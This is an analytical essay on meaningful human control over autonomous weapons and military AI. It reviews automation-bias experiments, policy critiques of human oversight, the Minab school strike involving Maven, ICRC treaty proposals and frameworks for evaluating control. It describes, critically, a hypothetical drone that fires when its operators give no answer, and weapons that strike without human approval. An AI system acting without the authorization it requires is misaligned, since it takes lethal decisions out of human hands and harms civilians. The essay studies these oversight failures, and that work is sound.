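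The doctors were much more likely to give up a correct answer when the AI's wrong answer seemed well sourced. They kept their correct answer in 23 of 25 cases if none of the citations seemed to support the AI, but in only 8 of 23 if at least one did. These numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign supportive citations at random, so the experiment can't establish that the citations changed the doctors' minds. But it suggests that evidence meant to help people check a machine can also make its mistakes more convincing.

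The choice of denominator changes how serious automation bias looks. In the cases just described, the doctors gave up a right answer 17 times. That is about 2% of all 736 decisions, but 35% of the 48 cases in which the doctor had been right and the AI wrong. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology experiment, reports a rate of about 7% because it divides 38 such reversals by all 560 assessments. Even so, the AI's advice spoiled 38 judgements and corrected only 29. An evaluator of oversight needs the rate among cases where the machine is wrong, because oversight is supposed to catch those cases.

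The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed an AI's suggested labels. Participants were less likely to correct the AI's errors when doing so took extra effort or when they viewed AI more favourably.

### Accuracy and control

Most of these experiments measure accuracy, which is not the same as control. A person who accepts every output of a machine that is right 98% of the time will also be right 98% of the time, but may have no idea when the machine is wrong. Someone who often overrules the machine by mistake will score lower, even though that person influences the outcome.

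NATO's working description requires people to make informed choices in time to influence the system. In a typical experiment, participants can always change the answer before anything happens, and researchers usually give them enough time to do so. The experiment therefore tests only whether a person can make an informed choice about a single case. To measure control, experimenters would also have to test whether people can notice a problem and stop or redirect the machine before it does harm.

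Some accuracy figures are still more informative about control than others. Chanda and colleagues report that the doctors switched to the AI's answer in 64.3% of cases where they had been wrong and the AI was right, and kept their own answer in 64.6% of cases where they had been right and the AI was wrong. Together these rates show how much a person's decision depends on whether the machine is correct. A person who always defers to the machine would score 100% on the first rate and zero on the second.

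### Green's case against oversight on paper

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, reviewed 41 policy documents, including laws, official guidance and manuals. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by machine, fourteen insist on human discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. Green focuses on oversight when each decision is made, such as when a judge considers an algorithm's advice about releasing a defendant.

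He argues that all three kinds of policy assume abilities that people often lack. An agency can comply with a ban on solely automated decisions by adding somebody who approves everything. Giving that person real discretion may not help, because people are bad at judging when an algorithm is wrong. Police in London, for example, judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges do overrule risk scores, but often to detain people the algorithm recommended releasing.

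The policies that ask for meaningful oversight expect reviewers to understand the algorithm and weigh all the relevant information. Green cites experiments in which explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more, and others in which automation bias persisted after training. He also sees a basic mismatch when agencies adopt algorithms because they predict better than staff, then ask the same staff to catch the algorithms' mistakes.

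Green also complains that these policies make faulty algorithms look safe and shift the blame to the people using them. After a false facial recognition match led Detroit police to arrest the wrong man, the police chief blamed the investigators, even though he had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

Green would still let an agency rely on human oversight, but only if the agency first shows that it works. Developers would first test the algorithm with lay people in a laboratory, where they can find problems quickly and cheaply, and then with the professionals who will use it. The agency would publish its justification, seek approval from the public or a democratically accountable body, and keep monitoring after adoption. In 2021 Green found no policy that required anyone to test people and algorithms together before deployment.

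His demand for evidence applies as easily to weapons as to courts, but some of his own evidence may be harder to apply to weapons. It is often hard to tell whether a judge was right to overrule a risk score, because nobody can observe what a detained person would have done if released. A weapons evaluator can at least stage a test in which they know the correct identity of every vehicle.

### Can training and design restore oversight?

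Green's evidence shows that people often oversee machines badly, but not that they can't learn to do it well. He mentions one encouraging case from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where an algorithm helps child-welfare staff decide which families to investigate. An evaluation found that the staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors.

The most relevant military evidence comes from *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), which repeated the aircraft experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the aircraft against a guide, civilians switched to the AI's wrong answer an estimated 18.2% of the time, versus 8.3% for cadets.

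That is less than half the civilian rate, but the study was not a test of training. Nobody assigned people to West Point at random, and the cadets took part in 2025, three years after the civilians. The cadets were also much better at the task, getting 77% correct in practice compared with the civilians' 52%. Kahn and colleagues adjusted for this and several other differences, but they accept that they can't prove training was the cause. A short survey also involves none of the fatigue or danger of combat.

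Less reassuringly, the cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested (8.5% of the time, against 4.6% for one still undergoing testing). Kahn and colleagues see this as well-calibrated trust. But the researchers had randomised whether the advice was right separately from the description, so the description had no bearing on it. Real operators may likewise place unwarranted trust in a certificate that overstates what a machine can do.

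Experimental evidence suggests that some interface changes help. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research showing that people rely less on a machine's wrong advice if they have to decide before seeing it. Explanations help if they make the machine's answer easy to check. Green accepts that asking people to decide first can improve results. But deciding first is not a complete remedy. The doctors in Chanda's study had all recorded an answer first, and still abandoned a right one in 15 of the 23 cases where the AI's wrong answer seemed well supported.

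Changing who does what may also help. Rajpurkar proposes letting the AI read the X-rays it is confident about, giving the rest to doctors, and showing them its advice only when they are unsure. However, in a review of 52 healthcare studies cited in *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*, clinicians did better when they considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when one handed the work to the other.

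Rajpurkar's proposal could make the doctor and AI together more accurate while reducing human control, because no doctor would see the cases in which the AI was confident and wrong. The base-defence machine works in much the same way, engaging vehicles above a 70% threat estimate without human approval.

This evidence weighs against Green's pessimism, but it strengthens his case for testing. If oversight depends on the operators' training, the screen layout and the division of work, an agency can't assume that its own oversight will work just because oversight worked elsewhere.

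### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit a school in Minab, in southern Iran. The strike killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children, according to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a partisan newsletter article that relays a Bloomberg investigation. Cummings had judged in 2019 that the Tomahawk met her standard for certification.

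According to Erfan's account of Bloomberg's reporting, officials involved in an internal Pentagon review blamed flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staffing cuts and over-reliance on AI. Newsweek (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, also reports ignored warnings. The AI system was Maven, made by the American company Palantir. Maven combines data from many sources and uses computer vision to help identify targets. Kahn and colleagues report that an Army corps using Maven with 20 people matched a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 in the Iraq war. According to Newsweek, Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours.

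The title of a French article, *Les enquêteurs du Pentagone affirment que l'IA de Palantir est à l'origine*, attributes the strike to Palantir's AI, but the text lists excessive use of Maven as one of several contributing factors.

Outlook India (2026) reports in *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault. Palantir's account and the officials' could both be true, because software can process an outdated record exactly as its makers intended, and over-reliance is a failure in how people use it. In that case, a test of the software alone might have found nothing wrong.

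The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, according to Newsweek. Without them, outsiders can't know what Maven displayed about the school, how long anyone examined the target, or whether the reviewers could tell how old the images were. They also don't know who received the warnings and whether that person had the authority to cancel the strike. These details would determine whether people had real control over the strike or only a nominal role.

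US Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. The new checks will help only if they draw on better information. Before the Belgrade embassy bombing, reviewers also checked the target, but every database they used listed the embassy at its old address.

A single strike can't show how often people using Maven make such mistakes, because nobody outside the military knows how many outdated records they caught. It also can't show that people would have done better without Maven. The analysts in the Belgrade case also picked the wrong building, and they didn't have it.

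## What is the case for judging the machine alone?

Testing people and machines together is slow and expensive, and a skilled crew can mask a machine's faults. Some weapons may be unacceptable whoever operates them, and with others the last useful human decision may come before launch. These are reasons to examine the machine separately, but it is less clear that examining it alone would be enough.

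### Fixed machines and changing crews

An armed force may keep a weapon for decades while its operators are replaced every few years. A certificate for the machine covers every copy built to the same specification and stays valid when the crew changes. A certificate for a particular crew and its machine, taken literally, would expire as soon as a crew member left.

It is also easier to run many tests on a machine than on a person. When testers run n independent trials and see no failures, they can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 3/n. Suppose that the machine in NATO's base-defence scenario can process 10,000 simulated approaches overnight, while a lookout can judge 200 in a day. If neither failed, the testers could be 95% confident that the machine's failure rate was below 0.03%, but only that the lookout's was below 1.5%. To draw conclusions about lookouts in general,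 they would need to test many more of them. After a software update, the testers could run the same 10,000 approaches on the machine again, whereas a lookout who repeated a test might remember some of the approaches.

However, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) warns in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) that machine learning could change how a weapon functions after someone has activated it. The specification would then no longer match the weapon. Even software that never changes has to work at night, in bad weather and against an enemy who is trying to hack or deceive it. For such reasons, the ICRC considers autonomous weapons inherently less reliable in armed conflict than in peacetime. The 10,000 simulated approaches support a conclusion only about similar approaches.

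Evaluators also need to know how much crews vary. With identical machines, lookout A wrongly engaged 833 civilian vehicles and lookout B about 20. Testing the machine alone gives a more precise result but leaves out this variation. A joint certificate could instead specify a role, such as a lookout with certain training and recent practice, and testers could sample people who qualify. The argument still supports testing the machine first, and evaluators should do so because it takes few resources and saves them from assembling crews for a machine that would fail anyway.

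### What every crew needs from a machine

Lena Trabucco, a specialist in AI and international law, begins an article for West Point's Modern War Institute with an imaginary drone strike. The drone detects enemy forces in a vehicle, predicts that they will enter a residential area in 15 seconds, and prompts its operators to authorize a strike. The operator is still deliberating with three seconds left. The drone receives no answer, fires with one second left, and kills six noncombatants.

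Trabucco tells the story to direct attention away from the operator and towards the designers and planners. The story also makes a good case for inspecting the machine, because an inspector could have rejected this drone by reading in its design that the software fires when nobody answers. A faster crew would trigger that rule less often, but the rule would still be there.

The ICRC wants a treaty to require several such properties. As far as feasible, users would have to be able to supervise the weapon, intervene in time and switch it off. Where they can't, the weapon would need a mechanism that destroys or neutralises it. The treaty would also limit how long the weapon operates, over what area, and how many targets it engages. A draft that a UN expert group considered in 2026 would require predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability, as well as testing in realistic and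 varied conditions, according to the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026).

Some treaties already depend on properties of a weapon that an inspector can check without assessing the people who use it. A 1907 convention required certain naval mines to become harmless when their users lost control of them. The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions exempts weapons that release fewer than ten explosive submunitions, provided that each submunition can detect and engage a single object and has electronic self-destruction and self-deactivation features.

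But a stop function is useful only if someone can use it in time. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020), a study of American policy, distinguishes control by design, which relies on a dependable machine, from a "finger on the button" for emergencies. The second kind depends on a person as well as a machine, and inspectors can only partly determine whether the two work together.

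Suppose a weapon warns its operator two seconds before firing and the stop command takes 1.5 seconds to arrive. That leaves half a second, which is about how long Cummings says a fully attentive person needs to see a problem and react. Inspectors could reject the weapon on those two measurements. If the warning came ten seconds ahead, the operator would have 8.5 seconds, and no measurement of the machine could show whether a tired person with four screens would understand the situation in time. The machine sets an upper limit on the control anyone can have, but an operator may have much less.

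Predictability has a similar limitation. *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2021) holds that meaningful human control requires operators to know that a system is reliable and suits the context. A weapon can be reliable without its operators knowing when to rely on it. The ICRC likewise says that a technical feature such as self-deactivation is not enough to satisfy an attacker's duty to take all feasible precautions. The attacker may have to use a different weapon if it would let people intervene and so reduce harm to civilians.

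### The burden of proof

A joint test can conceal a defect that a test of the machine alone would find. In the invented base-defence figures, the machine overrated threats, but lookout B corrected nearly all the resulting mistakes. The machine might therefore have passed a joint test with B, and nobody would have noticed the defect until somebody like A took over. A maker could also write demanding crew qualifications into the certificate, then blame an accident on a crew that fell short of them.

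In her Technology and Society article, Cummings placed the burden of proof on the arms industry and the military branches that buy its products. Both would have to certify, under international standards that did not yet exist, that the weapon can be used safely and has strong safeguards against hacking. She would also require the weapon to outperform people at identifying the target, responding to events and following the rules of engagement.

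Who carries this burden matters because evidence about rare battlefield conditions will usually be scarce. If makers and buyers carry it, a lack of evidence keeps the weapon out of service, whereas critics would have to find the failures in a machine they probably can't examine.

Cummings also objected that the United States indemnifies weapons manufacturers against battlefield accidents. She thought this policy should be banned, not autonomous weapons, and she expected greater accountability to curb irresponsible use. A manufacturer that pays nothing for an accident has less reason to look for defects that might cause one, although a military customer can still refuse to buy again.

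This is a strong argument about who should supply the proof, but it doesn't settle what they should have to prove. The maker could also be required to supply proof for the human and machine together. Trabucco points out that an operator may react differently to a 95% chance that a target is an enemy than to a 5% chance that it isn't, though the two mean the same thing. The maker chooses the wording, and only a test with operators will show whether it chose badly. If only the machine were certified, the maker would not be held responsible for a bad choice, because the number on the screen was correct.

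Ending the indemnity might encourage joint certification. A maker that had to pay for accidents would want to specify who may operate its weapon, after what training and in what conditions, and those terms make up much of a joint certificate. A good crew's skill could mask a defect in the machine, so evaluators could record the machine's own output during the joint test and report it separately from the joint results.

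### Weapons that may be unacceptable with any crew

The ICRC (2026) favours a "two-tier" approach that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and restrict the others. Its representative, Gisel, told reporters in August that bans were essential for unpredictable weapons and for those that target people directly (Al-Monitor, 2026).

The case for both bans starts from the fact that the person who activates an autonomous weapon doesn't choose the specific target, and probably won't know what the weapon will strike, or exactly when and where. Yet the law of war requires people to judge whether an attack is lawful. The ICRC concludes that users have to make this judgement when they activate the weapon, for every strike that might follow across the whole area and period in which it is active, allowing for changes they could reasonably foresee.

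Users can't do this if they have no idea how the weapon will behave. The law already prohibits weapons that nobody can direct at a specific military target, or whose effects nobody can limit as the law requires. The ICRC argues that this prohibition covers a weapon whose output its user cannot understand, predict or explain, and compares using one to firing blind. Its main examples are complex swarms, whose behaviour people may be able to forecast only as a range of probabilities, and weapons that keep learning after activation.

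The second example is less convincing as it stands. Artillery crews work with probabilities too, since no two shells land in the same place, yet nobody considers all artillery indiscriminate. The range of likely outcomes has to be narrow enough to judge, and the ICRC asks for "a reasonable degree of certainty" without giving a number. A high average score wouldn't show that the range is narrow enough. The best AI models that Kelly and colleagues tested made few errors, but those errors were hard to foresee.

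The case against anti-personnel weapons rests on how quickly a person's legal status can change. Soldiers may not attack an enemy who is surrendering or lies wounded and defenceless. They may attack civilians only while those civilians take a direct part in the fighting. The ICRC describes situations in which a weapon's sensors might register much the same thing in lawful and unlawful cases:

- A soldier laying down a rifle to surrender may move like one who is about to shoulder it.
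- A civilian who steals weapons from a base for personal gain remains protected, but one who steals them to help the enemy does not.
- Belgium and France read a white flag as surrender, while Canada and the United States read it as a wish to negotiate.

The ICRC's August working paper added two dangers outside the battlefield. Police might acquire such weapons, although human rights law allows them to use force only as a last resort, and armed groups or criminals might acquire them too. The paper proposed a treaty clause against autonomous weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or with a target profile that represents people. The wording closely resembles that of the 1997 ban on anti-personnel landmines, which does not cover mines that target vehicles.

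The UN draft contained no such clause. Negotiators had also removed a rule limiting autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. The ICRC wanted that rule back because other objects can stop being military objectives before the strike. For example, a civilian bus that carries soldiers in the morning may carry only civilians by the afternoon. Even so, the ICRC called the draft a strong enough basis for negotiations.

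Those negotiations have not begun. On 20 November 2026, the ICRC (2026) regretted that the review conference of the UN weapons convention had failed to agree on a clear and immediate mandate for them. It discussed the anti-personnel ban again on 3 December in a blog article, *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026).

Cummings opposes bans partly because they would exclude future weapons that make fewer mistakes than people. If a machine could recognise surrender more reliably than a frightened 19-year-old soldier, the ICRC's clause might lead to more deaths. The ICRC asserts that only humans can reliably assess such situations, but it supports this with examples rather than measured error rates for humans or machines. This claim will be the weakest part of its case as machines improve.

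The other ground is legal and doesn't depend on how accurate machine perception is. Trabucco maintains that the law requires weapons to comply with it and does not explicitly require human control. The ICRC answers that the rules presuppose human judgement about the particular context, and that some of them address "those who plan or decide upon an attack". If the law is about results, a good enough test score for the machine might one day justify an anti-personnel weapon, but no score would if the law requires a person to make the judgement.

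Both proposed bans cover how people use a weapon as well as how its makers design it. An inspector can see that a target profile describes a human body, but not that a user will load such a profile next year. The reason for the bans is what a user can know when activating the weapon. They amount to a conclusion that every pairing of a crew with such a weapon would fail. Inspectors could then apply that conclusion, at least to the design, by looking at the weapon alone.

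### When people decide everything before launch

The Tomahawk missile is the best candidate for a weapon that could be approved by testing the machine alone. In Cummings's account of strikes on fixed, well-mapped targets, planners choose the target and get it approved days or weeks ahead, so the pilot who drops the bomb has little left to decide. Pilots can call off an attack if they notice civilians, but they are also flying the aircraft to its release point and watching for missiles. Cummings has no more faith in a person using a camera to redirect a weapon in its last seconds of flight. If these late decisions are worth so little, an accurate missile can replace the pilot without much loss of control. *Meaningful Human Command* similarly explores directives that people construct before they deploy an autonomous system.

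However, the ICRC wouldn't count a missile as an autonomous weapon if a person had picked its target. Its definition covers weapons that select their own targets, and excludes those that are autonomous only in navigation or in locking on to a target already defined. So evaluators can learn little from the Tomahawk's record about the weapons that worry them most.

Human decisions still need to be evaluated when they are moved to before launch. Cummings herself writes that these weapons only make mistakes when a person enters the wrong data or picks the wrong target. Such a mistake led to the bombing of the Chinese embassy, and officials' account of the Minab school strike points to a similar failure. As missiles improve, a larger share of errors comes from the planners and their databases, which a test of the missile doesn't evaluate.

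The target can also change during the flight. A Tomahawk flies at about the speed of an airliner, so it takes roughly two hours to cover 1,000 miles, and an empty building can fill up in that time. This might matter for an office building, but may hardly matter for a bridge at night.

### Denied, boxed and supervised autonomy

In *The Ethical and Legal Implications of Autonomy in Weapons Systems*, the legal scholar Daniele Amoroso and the philosopher Guglielmo Tamburrini examine three general policies, including setting limits in advance and letting the weapon act within them. They find a serious weakness in each. The last column of the table below adds how much inspecting the machine could settle under each policy.

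| Policy | What it requires | Weakness | What inspecting the machine could settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denied autonomy | The weapon never selects and engages targets by itself | It would outlaw long-accepted defences against incoming missiles, which work in predictable surroundings with little risk to civilians | Almost everything, since the weapon either has such a mode or doesn't |
| Boxed autonomy | People fix the target type, area and time, and the weapon acts freely within them | Civilians may enter the area, or unforeseen targets appear, after activation | Whether the weapon stays within its limits, but not whether people chose them well |
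| Supervised autonomy | A person watches and can stop an attack | Attacks may be too fast to follow, and automation bias discourages people from stepping in | Whether the override works, but not whether anyone will use it in time |

The Harpy NG illustrates the problem with boxed autonomy. This loitering munition circles over an assigned area for several hours, looks for targets that match set parameters, and dives into them. The assumptions that justified launching it may no longer hold by the time it finds a target.

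Amoroso and Tamburrini therefore reject a single rule for all weapons. By default, a person would choose every target, with software at most suggesting options, but states could agree on exceptions. Human supervision could be enough for purely defensive systems that fire only at objects, such as the Phalanx naval gun, because waiting for a person to choose each target would endanger the people behind it. If poor communications made closer control impossible, a weapon might select targets for a person to approve, provided that people had planned the targets beforehand or the surroundings were as orderly as the high seas. They would accept boxed autonomy only within limits of space and time so tight that every targeting decision can reliably be traced to a person.

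Amoroso and Tamburrini describe this policy as prudential, differentiated and principled. It is prudential because the strict default serves as a precaution as long as states disagree about whether more autonomy would be safe. It is differentiated because it allows agreed exceptions. It is principled because each exception must preserve three functions of human control. People must be able to keep a malfunction from harming civilians, somebody must be legally responsible for what the weapon does, and a moral agent must make the decisions that affect people's lives.

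Better machines and better tests of them are relevant to the prudential part. Good results could persuade states to agree on more exceptions, and they also matter for the first of the three functions. But a machine could pass any test of accuracy without anyone being answerable for its decisions, and passing wouldn't make those decisions a moral agent's. If Amoroso and Tamburrini are right about these functions, no test of the machine alone could be sufficient.

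### Necessary, but sufficient only for rejection

Approving any autonomous weapon requires a machine-level test, because some faults make control impossible for every crew. Such a fault is also enough to reject the weapon, so the drone that fires when nobody answers can be rejected without a trial with operators.

This holds only for faults that no crew could compensate for. An evaluator who rejected the base-defence machine just because it overrates threats would also reject its pairing with lookout B. B's results may be acceptable, depending on the standard the evaluator applies to the pair.

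Passing the machine test is not enough for approval. Lookout A has a machine identical to B's, and planners can send an accurate missile to the wrong building. The ICRC, which proposes some of the strictest rules for the machine itself, also wants the UN draft to keep its separate, detailed requirements for human judgement and control.

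## Should the evaluation reach beyond the operator and the machine?

The bomber crew that hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade struck the coordinates they were given, so they and their aircraft would probably have passed an evaluation. The mistake came from analysts and databases far away. Several philosophers and military researchers think that evaluating only the operator and the machine is often too narrow, because the people with the most influence over an outcome are somewhere else. They make a good case about where control lies, but it is harder to say how anyone could test a system that includes all those people, or who would answer for it.

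### Tracking and tracing

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, by Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) of Delft University of Technology, provides the philosophical basis for this view by adapting a theory of moral responsibility to machines. Under that theory, developed by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, people are responsible for an action if their way of deciding responds to reasons and is their own. Someone with severe agoraphobia may know that they ought to go out and help a stranger in the street but be unable to, so their behaviour does not respond to that reason. A victim of brainwashing may respond to reasons, but the reasons are somebody else's. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat an autonomous system as part of the means by which people decide and act, and apply the same two conditions to it.

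Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven call their version of the first condition tracking, which requires a system to respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances. The term comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who argued that a belief counts as knowledge only if the person would have believed otherwise had the facts been different. Suppose a commander wants to call off a strike if children are at the target. The system tracks that reason if it would hold fire if children were there and go ahead if there were none. One correct result doesn't establish this, and even a long run of them may not. They mention a program that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies, apparently without error, by looking for snow in the background, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

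An evaluator can measure tracking, at least in part, by changing one relevant fact and checking whether the outcome changes. With lookout A in the base-defence example, changing a vehicle from hostile to civilian would have made almost no difference to what happened to it.

The other condition, tracing, requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to be able to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also be able to understand that others may justifiably hold them responsible for those effects. That person need not be in control at the moment of the harm. A drunk driver, for example, may be unable to avoid a crash but is responsible for it because of the earlier decision to drink before driving.

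With machines, the earlier decision may be someone else's. Airliners have systems that steer them away from a collision, and pilots normally defer to these systems in a split-second emergency. Van den Hoven argues that a pilot has a duty to check beforehand, personally or through others, whether the cockpit will let him do what he ought to do. If he could have checked and didn't, he may be responsible for an accident he could no longer prevent. If he did all he could but the engineers or inspectors he relied on neglected their part, they are responsible. Designers therefore must not make such checks impossible or unduly difficult.

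### Control from a distance

Neither condition requires an operator. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that a system may be under meaningful human control without always tracking its operator's reasons, as long as it sufficiently tracks those of other relevant people, such as designers or legislators. For example, a self-driving car should follow a public authority's traffic rules, and perhaps not a driver's peculiar interpretation of them.

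They also describe a car that can't deal safely with pedestrians and cyclists. It could still be under meaningful human control if road planners gave automated vehicles separate lanes. An evaluator who tested the car and its passenger in such a lane might reasonably pass them, but the result would depend on the planners and on whoever keeps cyclists out of the lane, neither of whom the test would examine.

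The person who meets the tracing condition can be just as remote. They may be an engineer, or a commander who approved the use of a weapon days before it found a target. This makes the account useful for weapons that people control mainly by setting limits in advance, since there may be nobody at the controls to test.

The strongest argument for evaluating several people together comes from a case in which nobody meets the tracing condition. A weapon's programmers know its limitations well but don't feel responsible for its use, because they expect commanders to make the moral decisions. The commanders accept that responsibility, but poor training leads them to overestimate the weapon. Nobody intends any misuse. An evaluator who asked the programmers about the software and the commanders about their duties would get good answers from both, and could miss the fault, which is that no single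 person both understands the weapon and accepts moral responsibility for its use.

The account has one weakness as a standard for evaluation in that a commander who knows that a weapon can't obey the law of war, but uses it anyway in an unlawful attack to gain a military advantage, satisfies both conditions. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept this because they regard meaningful human control as necessary but not sufficient for acceptable use.

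The literal wording of the tracing condition is more troubling for an evaluator because it requires so little. Only one person has to be "in the position to understand", so an engineer who left the company five years ago might qualify. Yet Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that the purpose of tracing is to have people who are able and motivated to prevent harm, not just somebody to blame afterwards. The departed engineer can't prevent anything, so an evaluation that served this purpose would have to be stricter than the wording.

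### Matching responsibility to authority and ability

A larger Delft group that included van den Hoven tried to turn the two conditions into something engineers could use. In *Meaningful human control: actionable properties for AI system development*, Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2022) proposed four properties and applied them to two imaginary systems, a car that drives itself while its driver supervises and a hiring program that scores recorded video interviews and passes the best candidates to the next round.

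The first property is an explicit "moral operational design domain". Carmakers already define an operational design domain, the conditions in which the automation is meant to work, such as types of road and weather. The moral version also specifies where people ought to use the system. For example, people can use a hammer to injure someone, but they ought to use it on nails. For the hiring program, the employer's wish to handle more applications may conflict with the candidates' wish to decide how they present themselves. The designers have to settle such conflicts openly.

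The second property is that people and machines have compatible pictures of the situation and of each other. It is dangerous when the driver believes that the car is in control while the car operates as if the driver were. The fourth property requires explicit links between what the AI does and what people decided. Anyone who makes a decision with moral implications should know at the time that they are responsible for it, and investigators should be able to trace any later consequence back to the decisions that led to it. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues want people to log these decisions, and acknowledge that this may demand more than the original tracing condition. A log would partly solve the problem of the departed engineer, because it would show what the engineer decided and whether anyone took over the responsibility.

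The third property matters most in deciding how much the evaluation should cover. Drawing on work by Frank Flemisch and others, the Delft group argue that people's responsibility should not exceed their authority, and that their authority should not exceed their ability. Ability includes skill, information, tools and time. The driver of the automated car has full authority because they may take over whenever they like, but they have almost no ability if the car alerts them only at the last second. The manager who has the final word on hiring is in a similar position if they merely sign the program's list.

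An evaluator who applies this rule sometimes has to look beyond the operator and the machine. The F-15 pilots over northern Iraq had authority to fire, but the information they needed was aboard the radar aircraft, so the evaluator would have to include its crew. Under this rule, an evaluation can end once it covers every source of the information and authority that the operator needs.

It is still a rule for making judgements, not a measurement. There is no common unit for responsibility and ability, and only gross mismatches, such as an alarm that leaves less time than a person needs to react, are beyond dispute. The group likewise expect the boundaries of their first property to remain blurred because people disagree about morals.

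### Control through the targeting process

Armed forces make many of the important decisions about an attack before anyone operates a weapon. Merel Ekelhof, a researcher on military targeting and law, argues that human control over force lies in the whole targeting process, in which people set objectives, develop and vet targets, choose weapons and plan missions. A pilot who releases a guided bomb at coordinates that others have approved may never see the target. In her view, looking for control only in the relationship between that pilot and the bomb would be a mistake.

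Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven examine a related argument by Roorda, who claims that commanders can keep sufficient control over an autonomous weapon by following NATO's targeting procedures, even if nobody takes part in the final attack. Roorda reasons that commanders who follow the procedures will use the weapon only where it behaves as they intend. If they use it elsewhere, they have plainly made that decision themselves and are to blame for it. Peter Asaro, by contrast, insists that a person must decide to start each attack close to the time it happens.

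The two Delft philosophers side with Roorda on one point. Control does not require a person to be near the effect in space or time, and institutions with clear duties are part of what makes control possible. But they reject his assumption that existing procedures will be enough for future weapons. They cite Dan Saxon, a former prosecutor at the international criminal tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, on what a general would have to consider before using an autonomous weapon:

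- the range, accuracy and explosive power of the weapon compared with one that people operate, and whether civilians may be in the area
- whether the weapon can comply with the law of war in that particular place
- how much supervision the mission requires
- whether the staff could switch the weapon off immediately
- whether an enemy could tamper with the software or take it over
- how well the operators have trained, if there are any

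A procedure can require a general to weigh all this, but it can't ensure that the general is able to. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven add that people who rely on computers may feel less responsible for the results, whatever their formal duties.

Control over the bombing of the Chinese embassy did lie in the targeting process, as Ekelhof's view implies, but the process failed despite all its reviews. An evaluator who accepts this view therefore has to find out whether the process catches bad targets. A file showing that every office approved the target is weak evidence that it does, because the file on the embassy would have looked much the same.

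In the strategic layer of Cummings's 2019 proposal, a senior decision-maker certifies a target. This covers only part of this process, because the decision-maker relies on analysts, maps and databases that certification does not test.

### Three layers and three periods

Other researchers extend the evaluation to everything that shapes a system, from the first policy decision to the review after its use. Ilse Verdiesen, Santoni de Sio and Virginia Dignum devised a framework for human oversight of autonomous weapons. It has three layers and three periods, which together give nine places where people can exercise control. Boardman and McNeish consider it perhaps the most comprehensive framework of its kind in the literature, and believe it applies to military AI generally. The table gives some of their examples.

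| Layer | Before deployment | During deployment | After deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | National AI policies, legal review of new weapons | Rules of engagement, legal advice to commanders | Evaluating whether policies worked, sharing good practice |
| Socio-technical (people using technology in an organisation) | Training, dividing tasks between people and machines | Operating procedures, recording who is responsible for which effects | Analysing serious incidents, reporting failures and misuse |
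| Technical | Testing, checking the quality of training data | Testing linked systems, setting limits for a mission | Using data from operations to retrain the AI |

The framework is useful for finding gaps. A force with excellent tests and training but no way to report that people have lost control would have a gap in the right-hand column. Boardman and McNeish's own examples also have a gap, because they include checks on an AI system's training data but none on whether the maps, images and databases that people rely on during operations are up to date. Out-of-date information led to the strike on the embassy, and officials blame it in part for the strike on the school in Minab. The framework has room for such a check, probably in the middle of the table, but an evaluator who only worked through the examples could miss it.

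It also does not specify what counts as a pass. An armed force could present some evidence in all nine places and still assign lookout A to the screen. Boardman and McNeish recognise that much work remains here, and call for specific methods for each phase of a system's life.

In a critical review that Boardman and McNeish cite, Tsamados and Taddeo found that the prominent model of control during use is a supervisor who watches a system and steps in when necessary. Tsamados and his colleagues think this is inadequate for more complex interactions between people and AI, especially with foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind today's chatbots. They would treat control as collaboration among many human and artificial agents.

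If they are right, evaluators may have trouble identifying the pair they should test. An analyst may work with several AI systems in an hour, and each system may also serve other analysts and use other systems' output. Twelve analysts and eight systems can form 96 pairs. Testing all 96 would still miss what happens when one pair's conclusion becomes another pair's starting point.

### How two vehicles become a high-value target

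NATO's intelligence-fusion scenario involves this kind of connection. Intelligence fusion combines information from many sources into one account of a situation. In the scenario, two vehicles become a high-value target as successive AI systems process information about them.

Suppose the chain has three AI systems. A different analyst works with each one, and a commander makes the final decision.

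| AI system | What it concludes | What its analyst checks | What its analyst doesn't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image recognition | The two vehicles are of a type that an armed group uses (80% likely) | Whether the vehicles in the images look like that type | That a strike may depend on the answer |
| Link analysis | If so, they belong to the escort of the group's leader (80% likely) | Whether the routes and phone signals fit the escort's habits | That the identification of the vehicles is uncertain |
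| Target ranking | If so, the leader is travelling in one of them (80% likely) | Whether the leader is on the approved list and the timing fits | That both earlier conclusions are uncertain |

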